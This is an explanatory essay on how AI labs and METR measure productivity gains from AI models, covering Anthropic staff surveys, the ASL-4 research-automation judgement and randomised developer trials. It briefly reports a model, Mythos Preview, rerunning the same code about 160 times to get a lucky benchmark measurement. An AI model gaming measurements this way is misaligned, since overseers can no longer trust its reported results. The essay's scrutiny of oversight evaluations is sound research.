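Some people would decline AI even if it saved them time and nobody thought less of them for using it. There is little evidence of such people inside the labs. Anthropic's account of its interviews with employees mentions nobody who refused to use Claude on principle, although anyone who did might not have volunteered to be interviewed about it. People who object to AI in general also rarely apply to work at a company that builds it.

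The closest thing to a principled objection in the interviews concerns safety. One employee said they worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about their own skills. Losing those skills mattered to them mainly because they would no longer be able to use AI safely. Because the company uses its models to help build their successors, this concern extends beyond one person's career.

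Another employee said that it felt like coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job, but Anthropic doesn't suggest that they used Claude any less. METR has encountered the opposite refusal, from developers who would not work without AI.

Better models would resolve an objection based on poor quality. They wouldn't persuade someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, and would probably make that person more determined not to use it.

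## Are the gains that heavy users report real?

Heavy users probably do get more done because of AI, but their estimates of how much more are unreliable, especially the largest ones. In early 2026, METR looked closely at seven people who said AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable, and could not confirm the claim for any of them.

The best-known figures from inside a lab also come from asking staff. At Anthropic, the typical gain that staff reported rose from 50% in August 2025 to about fourfold in March 2026. The models improved a lot in those seven months, but Anthropic also asked different people, for different purposes.

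### What Anthropic's staff reported

A gain of 50% is the same as 1.5x, and a gain of 100% is 2x.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported gain | What Anthropic used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x (mean) | A study of how AI was changing work |
| For Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Fewer than 20 people | 2x (median), over 3x (mean) | Judging whether the model could automate research |
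| For Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 staff | 2x (median), 2.5x (mean) | Judging whether the model could automate research |
| For Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 people on research teams | About 4x | Estimating how far the model sped up AI progress |

The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* reports that the 50% gain in August 2025 was two to three times the gain a year earlier. That would put the earlier gain between 17% and 25%.

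The later figures come from system cards, in which Anthropic has to judge whether a new model is close to automating AI research. For Opus 4.5, it reported the gains of "power users", the people most likely to have gained a lot. *wunan's shortform* quotes a commentator who gives the power users' median gain as 2x and suspects that the numbers were inflated.

The 16 people who answered for Opus 4.6 gave estimates from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 gave a number, the 700% estimate alone raised the mean by 37 points. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 failed at a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would find straightforward. Both findings can be true, because a tool can double someone's output and still fail at tasks a beginner can do.

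The rise from 1.5x to 4x partly reflects changes in the surveys, since the August 2025 form had no answer higher than "more than 100%".

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure for the company as a whole. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The median of 100% among individual staff is compatible with this, because a lab's progress also depends on computing power and on work that AI doesn't help with, but it would be misleading as a figure for the whole company.

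### Sixteen people and a safety decision

Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey to estimate productivity, and also to ask its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It asked them because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had relied on to show that its models could not do a researcher's job. A yes would have suggested that the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic requires stricter safeguards.

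METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey in detail. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have had the same result whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at zero.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The title included "ASL 4", staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input to the decision, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

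In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) originally treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but dropped the point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

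METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

These criticisms suggest that staff may have understated what the model could do by itself. METR's other research, described below, suggests that people overstate how much AI increases their own output. The same 16 people could have made both mistakes in one survey, so it would be wrong to assume that lab staff always exaggerate.

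Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

### The dispute over 4x

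The Mythos Preview productivity poll was much larger. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4x. (A geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme answers. For answers of 1x, 4x and 16x it is 4x, while the ordinary mean is 7x.)

Anthropic used this figure to argue that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. It estimated that a 4x gain for individuals sped up overall progress by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take an individual gain roughly ten times larger, about 40x.

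Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x figure meant or how strongly the company believed it. Greenblatt thought a true 4x uplift for Anthropic's researchers was very unlikely, since it would mean they had to work four times as fast to get as much done without AI.

Greenblatt's own estimate for Mythos Preview was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both. It drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt thought employees who had considered the question in some detail would answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

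Greenblatt and Anthropic also disagreed about how much researcher uplift would double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt thought about 5x would be enough, far below Anthropic's 40x. A true 4x would therefore have put Anthropic close to its own threshold on Greenblatt's conversion, but far from it on Anthropic's. The 40x makes more sense if Anthropic regarded its poll as a rough measure of enthusiasm with no fixed relationship to researcher uplift, and Greenblatt asked the company to say so if that was what it meant.

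Anthropic then published more about the poll and its interpretation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed. The company has also said it thinks the true gain was somewhat below 4x.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

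METR also thinks 4x was probably too high. In comments that Anthropic printed in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR said it suspected that staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview. But it had not assessed Anthropic's method, and it expected the newer model to help more than Mythos Preview had.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that Greenblatt may have been too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times its earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

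If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. Greenblatt had estimated that a researcher uplift of 4x would raise the pace to 1.75x, so METR's figures imply an uplift of nearly 4x. The calculation combines two guesses with a benchmark trend that has wide error bars, and it covers newer models than Mythos Preview. Still, an estimate of 4x could have been far too high in March and roughly right by the autumn.

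### When developers misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

In other words, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developer thought it had taken about 50.

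The slowdown result is now dated. It came from developers using early-2025 tools on large codebases that they knew very well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's follow-up experiment gave an unreliable signal, mainly because so many developers refused to work without AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

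The gap between people's believed and measured gains is more relevant today. METR knows of no other study that measured gains experimentally and also asked the same group to estimate them on the same scale. Agreement among survey respondents doesn't show that they are right, because they could all be wrong in the same direction.

But misjudgment of this size would not explain the dispute over the 4x figure. The developers believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff had overestimated by the same factor, their true gain would have been about 2.8x. Subtracting 40 percentage points instead would give 3.6x. Both are well above Greenblatt's 1.55x.

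There is no good reason to expect the error to stay the same size, and staff who run several agents at once may find it harder to judge their time than people working on one task. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the gap between 4x and 1.55x comes from differences in what people are counting.

### Value instead of speed

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and, in three different ways, how much more valuable it made their work. The largest group was academics and PhD students, with 129 people, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed a company or team.

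The median speed gain was 3x. The medians for value were between 1.4x and 2x.

The speed figure is probably higher because it includes quick but unimportant work, like the dashboard in METR's example. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents also counted the full time such work would have taken by hand.

The answers on value were not very precise either. METR asked people how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI it would take to replace them. Someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value in one. METR expected the first two questions to give matching results, but they differed noticeably.

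When METR asked about other dates, the median respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3x in March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2025 figure fits what developers in the early trial believed at the time, but AI had in fact slowed them down, so the recalled gain may be mistaken too.

People who used AI more reported larger value gains, as did those who used Claude Code or Codex. This could be because heavy use pays off or because people who overrate AI use it more, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

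METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier findings of overestimates and lowered their answers towards the truth. They might also have lowered them too far, or had work that AI helps with less. If METR's preferred explanation is right, a lab could get more accurate answers by telling people about past overestimates before asking them, although that could also push the answers too low.

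The seven people who reported the highest gains each put their value gain at 10x or more on at least two of the three questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two more because their claims about their agents' abilities didn't match METR's sense of the technology. Two others gave too little detail to judge.

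The remaining person does seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that AI had increased the speed or quantity of the output more than its value. Agents can do a lot of work that achieves nothing. At Anthropic, for example, Mythos Preview once finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to try to get a lucky measurement.

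Seven cases are too few to discredit every large claim, and METR may have been unable to see some of the value. METR also did not make the same effort with people who reported small gains, some of whom may have understated them. Overall, METR considers averages of 1.4x to 2x plausible, but thinks people might have given lower answers if they had considered the question for longer.

METR also asked people what share of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29%. This suggests that people sincerely believe AI is valuable to them, but METR considers it weak evidence because the answers varied enormously, Claude had estimated the salaries, and most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

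The respondents were not typical technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. Around 70% of respondents were paid, an average of $200 each, which probably attracted some people with no strong views about AI. But people willing to complete a long survey about AI had probably thought about it more than most.

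### Evidence that does not rely on opinion

Output records from Anthropic suggest that at least some of the reported gains are real. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. When they followed the same employees over time, output rose as each person took up new AI tools.

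Following the same people over time rules out the possibility that AI users were simply better workers to begin with. But someone may take up a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it, and each item may be worth less when people produce more code or contracts. Still, a purely imaginary gain would not show up in these records.

Wilmers and colleagues also describe extra work that users may leave out when they estimate how much time AI saves them. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, work they would not have had without AI.

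An experiment can control what people work on. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which every participant had the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model as much as possible. Each participant had eight hours of their own active time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

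Everyone in this design can use AI, so developers have less reason to refuse to take part. They also can't inflate the result by switching to easy tasks such as dashboards. However, the design can't measure the gain over having no AI. Speeding up a script also suits AI unusually well, because each attempt quickly produces a clear score. A researcher deciding whether an odd result is real would probably gain less from the better model.

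The pilot makes the reported rise in gains during 2026 believable. If Opus 4.6 doubled someone's output on work like the pilot's, a further 1.8x would bring the total gain to 3.6x. The total could be much lower on the rest of their work.

Staff impressions sometimes differ from the results of Anthropic's own tests. In an internal test called CoBench, a model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but the company had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic thinks the test may have been unfair to Mythos 5.1, which tended to run shorter investigations. The impression could also be wrong, and Anthropic has published nothing that settles the question.

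Even so, Anthropic still relied mainly on impressions in that system card when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them. To judge the overall pace of research, Anthropic looked at the trend in its models' benchmark scores and at internal measures, many of which it kept confidential. It reported in that card, and again three weeks later in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, that the internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI.

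When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it cited specific achievements, such as software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. These examples are easier to check than remembered speedups, but they can't be turned into a multiplier, because a job that was infeasible by hand has no manual completion time for comparison.

### How to ask better

The simplest improvement is to ask about value, with a question such as "How long would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?" A dashboard then counts only for what it was worth. Questions about value are harder to answer than questions about speed, so METR used several versions and looked for contradictions between the answers. METR also found that people differed in which version they preferred.

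METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, ahead of the people who use the tools. A manager can see whether a project finished sooner and is less likely to be impressed that one step took only ten minutes. Managers have biases too, especially if they pushed their team to adopt AI or have to justify its cost. Asking both managers and users would at least show whether they disagree. Greenblatt also wanted to include leadership, and thought an outside body should run the survey so that results from different companies could be compared.

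A survey's respondents matter as much as its questions. A lab has a full list of its staff, so it could pick names at random and remind people until nearly all of them had replied. That would avoid the self-selection in Anthropic's August 2025 survey, which relied partly on people responding to Slack posts, and would include the light users left out of surveys limited to power users. A lab needs light users' answers to estimate its average gain. METR also advised Anthropic to record how long each respondent had used the model and what access they had.

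METR suggested wording questions about risk neutrally and either including an answer option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage. A larger sample would also help, because with 16 people each answer counts for more than 6% of the result.

METR has two further ideas to discourage exaggeration. One is to ask people what they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. The other is to survey the same people repeatedly, so that someone who predicted a gain of 2.5x by March 2027 would later have to say whether it had happened. Both might make people think harder before answering, though neither would prove an answer correct.

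### What outside assessors could check

An outsider with access to a lab can compare what staff say with internal records. METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably during 2026. Before the release of Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tried to assess whether AI had already dramatically accelerated the company's research. It had ten business days of access to the model for its own tests, which used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Tests like these can measure a model's capabilities, but not how much more an employee gets done with it.

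METR's longer assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, went much further. Bot Mutiny reports that it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, and that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR examined data on staffing, computing power and AI use. It also saw employee survey results, as Lorica notes, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. That is too few to estimate an average gain, but enough to ask people to explain their answers and compare the explanations with the records.

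METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The extra access led METR to disagree with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

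METR would like to ask the same survey questions inside several AI companies. OpenAI also let in outside assessors in late 2026, so it may become possible to compare two labs. For now, the public has a series of self-reports from Anthropic but nothing comparable from OpenAI. OpenAI's detailed usage records show how long each person's agents run, but they don't measure the value of the agents' work.

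## Are heavy users a self-selected group?

Heavy users are largely self-selected. People use AI more when they expect more from it, and in late 2025 some developers turned down a paid METR experiment because they would have had to do half their work without AI. But we can't infer from this how much heavy users' colleagues would gain by copying them. A colleague who rarely uses AI may have work that suits it badly, or may not have learned to use it yet.

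### A model of who uses AI

In what economists call Roy-style selection, each person uses AI if the gain outweighs the drawbacks for them. The gain is how much more useful work they would produce with it, and the drawbacks include the time it takes to learn or a dislike of supervising agents. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) model workers' adoption of chatbots this way, with encouragement from employers changing the gain and the drawbacks.

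The table shows four imaginary engineers. The percentages are shares of what each would produce over the next three months without AI.

| Engineer | Possible gain | Cost | Uses AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| B | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| C | 10% | 20% | No |
| D | 80% | 90% | No |

The two users, A and B, gain 70% on average, while the two non-users, C and D, would gain 45%. A manager who expected C and D to gain as much as A and B would overestimate their average gain by 25 percentage points.

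C and D look identical in the company's usage logs, but they have different reasons for not using AI. C has little to gain and is right to carry on without it. D has a lot to gain but would have to spend most of the next three months learning to use it. After that, D would need much less time for learning and would keep the 80% gain.

Users have more to gain than non-users, on average, as long as costs are unrelated to gains. The reverse can happen if the people with the most to gain also face the highest costs. If D's possible gain were 150% and the cost 160%, the two non-users' average possible gain would be 80%, more than the users'. A lab might have people like this, such as a senior researcher with many untested ideas and no free week to learn how to run agents.

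Experiments that give people AI at random can find large gains among people who are not obviously the most likely to use it at work. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), for example, found that AI helped less-educated people more than better-educated people, although it did not close the productivity gap between them.

The model also assumes that people know what they would gain. METR points out that people divide their time by the gains they perceive, and those perceptions may be wrong. People may also use a tool that slows them down today because they expect practice to help later. If people were only guessing, users and non-users would have the same potential gains on average, and heavy users would be a representative sample. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was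 slowing them down, so some choices about using AI are probably close to guesses.

### Two labs that look the same

Imagine a lab of 100 people who would all produce the same amount without AI. With AI, 20 of them produce 100% more, 60 produce 30% more and 20 gain nothing. The average output is:

**(20 × 2 + 60 × 1.3 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 1.38x**

If the other 80 people are just late adopters, they will eventually work like the top 20, and average output can approach 2x. The lab would then produce 45% more than it does now, even if the models never improved. If the differences come from the people and their tasks, average output will stay near 1.38x until the models improve.

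The truth could also be in between. If half of the 60 and half of the 20 are late, the average will rise to 1.69x.

In every case, the lab's logs today would show the same 20 people running most of the agents, and an accurate survey would find the same average gain of 38%. The cases differ in how much the other 80 people would gain if they worked like the heavy users, which nobody has observed yet.

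Measuring the heavy users more accurately would not help either. Even if the lab proved that the top 20 had doubled their output, it would still not know whether anyone else could.

### Selection by person

Comparing users with non-users can mislead in two ways. Heavy users may have been more productive before they had AI, so the comparison would overstate AI's effect. They may also gain more from AI than their colleagues would, so even an accurate measure of their gain would overestimate the benefit to everyone else.

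In *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among developers who used AI and by 75 a month among those who didn't. AI may have caused the difference, but developers on fast-growing projects may also have had more reason to start using it.

A researcher can account for differences in starting productivity by comparing people with themselves before and after they took up AI, as Anthropic and Microsoft have done with their own staff. But this comparison doesn't establish how much other people would gain. In the imaginary lab, it would correctly show that the heavy users had doubled their output, but a manager could still be wrong to expect the same from the rest.

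Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers about their use of AI for particular tasks. Some people used it for more tasks than others who did similar work. Measures of how well AI suits a person's job explained only about half of the variation between workers.

This mildly supports the view that light users are late adopters, because much of the variation doesn't come from the job as these measures describe it. But the unexplained half could also include lasting differences in skill or taste, or differences between jobs that a standard list of tasks misses. For example, two people may both "analyse data", but one makes routine charts while the other spends weeks working out whether a single odd result is real.

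### Selection by task

Heavy users also tend to use AI where it helps most, so their gains on AI-assisted tasks are larger than their gains across their whole job.

METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person actually spent. This gave an estimated time saving of about 1.5x to 13x. METR (2026) treats this as a rough upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

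Suppose that, before AI, someone at the top of that range spent 10 hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of task they now give to Claude Code. At 13 times the speed, those tasks would take 46 minutes, and the whole week's work would take just under 31 hours, an overall speedup of only 1.3x.

The same problem can affect estimates for a whole economy. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of job tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for each request by 80%, a fivefold speedup. METR objects that the fivefold figure comes from requests people chose to send. A translator may use Claude for an easy paragraph and translate the difficult ones without it, but both count as the same task. If the speedup applied to only half the work in those tasks, the same formula would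 give a gain of about 9%.

A light user whose work is less suited to AI could copy a heavy user's habits perfectly and still gain much less. If only two hours of their 40-hour week suited AI, even doing that work instantly would raise their output by about 5%.

### Selection by who answers

Surveys can exaggerate gains even if everyone who replies tells the truth. Suppose the imaginary lab sends everyone a questionnaire, and 60% of those who gain 100% reply, along with 30% of those who gain 30% and 10% of those who gain nothing. The lab gets 32 replies: 12 from the heaviest users, 18 from the middle group and two from people who gain nothing. The average gain among those who reply is 54%, compared with 38% for the whole staff.

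The response rate was 32%, about the same as Anthropic got from the staff it messaged directly in August 2025 and far higher than the 2% METR got by email in 2026. People with unusually low opinions of AI may also be keen to reply, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

Even if everyone answered the survey honestly, it would describe only how people use AI now, so selection by person and by task would remain.

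### METR's late-2025 experiment

The best evidence of selection comes from an experiment whose results were partly spoiled by selection. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial of AI's effect on open-source developers. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in its early-2025 trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

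Each developer chose tasks from their own projects and described them in advance. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, and the developer recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, the tasks where AI was allowed should have been about as hard as the tasks where it wasn't.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
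| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working 1.22 times as fast, and taking 4% less means working 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with either a useful gain or a small slowdown for each group. The returning developers may have had more practice with AI, but the intervals overlap too much to show that they gained more than the new developers.

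METR thinks these figures are probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for this reason. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

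Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens only after a developer has submitted a task. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would cut the time by 5% on seven of them and by 50% on the other three. If the developer holds back those three, the experiment will find a saving of 5%, when the average across all ten is 18.5%.

People who expect a lot from AI are overrepresented among its users, so comparing users with non-users tends to overstate what the typical person would gain. METR's trial underestimated the effect because many of these people stayed away or kept back the tasks best suited to AI. The effect on a typical developer in late 2025 was therefore probably larger than METR measured and smaller than the most enthusiastic users would have shown.

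The figures were too low by an uncertain amount. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error. But the missing developers include some of the most active AI users, who matter most for predicting what a lab full of heavy users would achieve.

Several other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers who would have worked without AI for more money. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of their AI-free tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the AI-free tasks they finished would be misleadingly quick, making AI seem less useful than it was.

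Developers who ran agents also found it hard to record their time, because they often did something else while an agent worked. Some said the quality of the finished work also differed, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A task that took the same time either way could have produced better code one way than the other.

The refusals show that developers expected AI to help them or enjoyed using it, but not that it saved them time. One member of the original group was torn about taking part again because "I really like using AI!" Another developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. People may avoid a task because it would be tedious to do by hand, even if AI wouldn't be any faster.

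### Were developers right about which tasks to hold back?

METR's data provide some evidence on whether heavy users are self-selected, because developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before learning whether they could use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used these estimates to look for differences between tasks.

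Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time tasks took by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks lowered its estimate.

Task length could also explain the difference. AI can only save an hour on a task that would take more than an hour by hand, so the first group contains longer tasks, and AI may help more with those. TFD also tried several ways of dividing the tasks and deliberately chose a cut-off that gave a large difference. The analysis doesn't estimate how uncertain the results are.

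TFD estimated a separate effect for each developer. The largest was a 25% time saving, compared with an average of 7% in the same model. These individual estimates are rough because each developer did only about 14 tasks, and only some of those allowed AI. The model adjusts for this by pulling each estimate towards the average, so the real differences between developers could be larger.

Finally, TFD guesses what the missing data would have shown by assuming that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that these would have resembled the most favourable cases in the sample. This raises the estimated saving to 20%, or 1.25x. TFD describes this as a rough exercise that leans towards a high estimate and doesn't truly correct for selection.

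Even this generous estimate is well below the doubling that heavy users achieve in the imaginary lab. But it assumes that the missing developers resembled those who agreed to do half their work without AI. If the missing developers had doubled their output, the data would not show it. The tools also date from 2025, and today's agents can handle much longer tasks.

### Who takes up coding agents first

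Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists who work with quantitative data, shows how much early users can differ from everyone else. In February and March 2026, 81% of respondents had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

Use of agents ranged from 39% among economists to 4% among education researchers, with political scientists at 25% and public health researchers at 6%. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the share of tenured professors. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use an agent. People with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use one as people with typically female names.

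Coding agents had been available for only about a year, too short a time to have led people to become economists or join top universities. These differences between users and non-users therefore existed before AI could have had any effect. They were also larger for agents than for AI in general, so heavy use of the newest tools may depend more on who people are than ordinary use does.

Users of coding agents also reported more output over the previous six months. They posted about 75% more working papers and started about 10% more empirical projects than other researchers in the same field and at the same career stage. They also submitted more grant proposals, but not more papers to journals.

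The agents may have caused some of this. Journal articles take a long time to finish, and agents may help more with starting a project than with perfecting it. But people who like to start many projects may also be quicker to try new tools. Anthropic adjusted for field, career stage and the week people replied, but not for university. If researchers at top universities post more working papers anyway, part of the 75% is unrelated to AI.

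Anthropic warns against reading these differences as effects of AI. It recruited participants for a study that offered free Claude accounts, and it expects them to be heavier users and more optimistic than people who did not reply. Even in this group, only one in five used an agent regularly.

The survey was the first stage of a randomised trial designed to separate the two explanations. Lyttelton and Wilmers ran the study at MIT with funding from Anthropic and the Gates Foundation. According to their recruitment notice, half of the participants would be offered Claude Code for two months, and the others would receive other compensation. Everyone would answer further surveys after three and six months.

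Because the offer is random, the two halves should be equally ambitious and come from equally good universities. The most interesting result will be for people who did not already use an agent. If the offer leads them to post many more papers, much of the original gap probably came from the tool. If it makes little difference, the early users were probably already more productive or better suited to agents. Two months may be too short to tell, since a paper can take much longer to write. Anthropic had not published any results by early December 2026.

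### Giving people the same work

An AI lab could learn more about its own staff from a similar experiment, most simply by having heavy and light users do the same tasks with the same tools. Nobody could then hold back a task or choose one that AI does especially well. METR's November 2026 pilot also gave everyone the same task, but it compared two AI models instead of heavy and light users.

Companies can also run short tests in which some people have no AI. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* describes a one-day trial that researchers ran at an Indian IT firm in July and August 2026. Employees worked on 14 programming tasks in two sessions of three and a half hours. The researchers gave some of them no AI, some a weak model and some a choice of models that included stronger ones, then graded the code with hidden tests. Giving up AI for a day is presumably easier to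 accept than giving it up for half of one's work over several months.

If a lab ran a trial like this, it could ask people in advance how much they normally used AI. If light users gained as much from AI as heavy users did, their light use would have to come from their normal tasks, their habits or their dislike of the tools, not from an inability to use them. If light users gained less, they might need practice or be less suited to working with agents. Repeating the trial after some training would help separate those two possibilities.

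The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing people with a new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost only about $10,000, although tests on experts could cost ten times as much. One weakness it identifies is that tasks with clear, gradable answers tend to be the ones AI companies train their models to do well.

### Encouraging people at random

To learn what would happen in normal work, a lab could encourage a random group of light users to use AI more. Nobody would have to give anything up. For example, a large lab could take 200 people whose output is 1.3x, like the middle group in the imaginary lab, and give a randomly chosen half coaching and help setting up agents. Suppose that six months later, 50 of the coached people and 10 of the others work the way heavy users do.

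If these people had merely been late, those who switched would now produce 2x. The coached group would average 1.65x and the other group 1.37x, a difference of 20%. If the heavy users had been special, switching would add nothing, and both groups would still average 1.3x. The lab can calculate the gain from switching like this:

**gain from switching = difference in average output ÷ difference in the share who switched**

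In the first case, this is 0.28 ÷ 0.4, or 0.7, which is the whole gap between 1.3x and 2x. If the coached group produced only 5% more than the others, switching would have closed about a quarter of it.

The lab has to compare everyone it coached with everyone it didn't. If it looked only at the 50 who switched, it would again be studying people who had chosen to use AI. It should also coach whole teams, because otherwise coached staff would pass on tips to colleagues in the comparison group. Measuring useful output would be the hardest part. The lab could ask managers to rate finished work without telling them who had been coached.

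The result would apply only to people who change how they work because of coaching. It wouldn't show much about the 50 who were coached and didn't change, and they may have the least to gain.

An older experiment shows that trying an AI assistant once can have a lasting effect on use. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to a randomly chosen subset of 453 professionals for a writing task. Two weeks later, the recipients were twice as likely as the others to use it in their real jobs, and after two months they were 1.6 times as likely. Some of them had evidently just been late to adopt it, since one trial was enough to start them using it. The experiment doesn't show how much they gained from it at work, and a chatbot is much easier to adopt than a team of agents.

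### Staggering access

A company can also give a new tool to some staff before others. One large technology firm did this with its sales and support staff in 2024 and 2025, according to the trial registration *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*. A randomly chosen group received a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listened to calls and made suggestions. The rest got the tools several quarters later.

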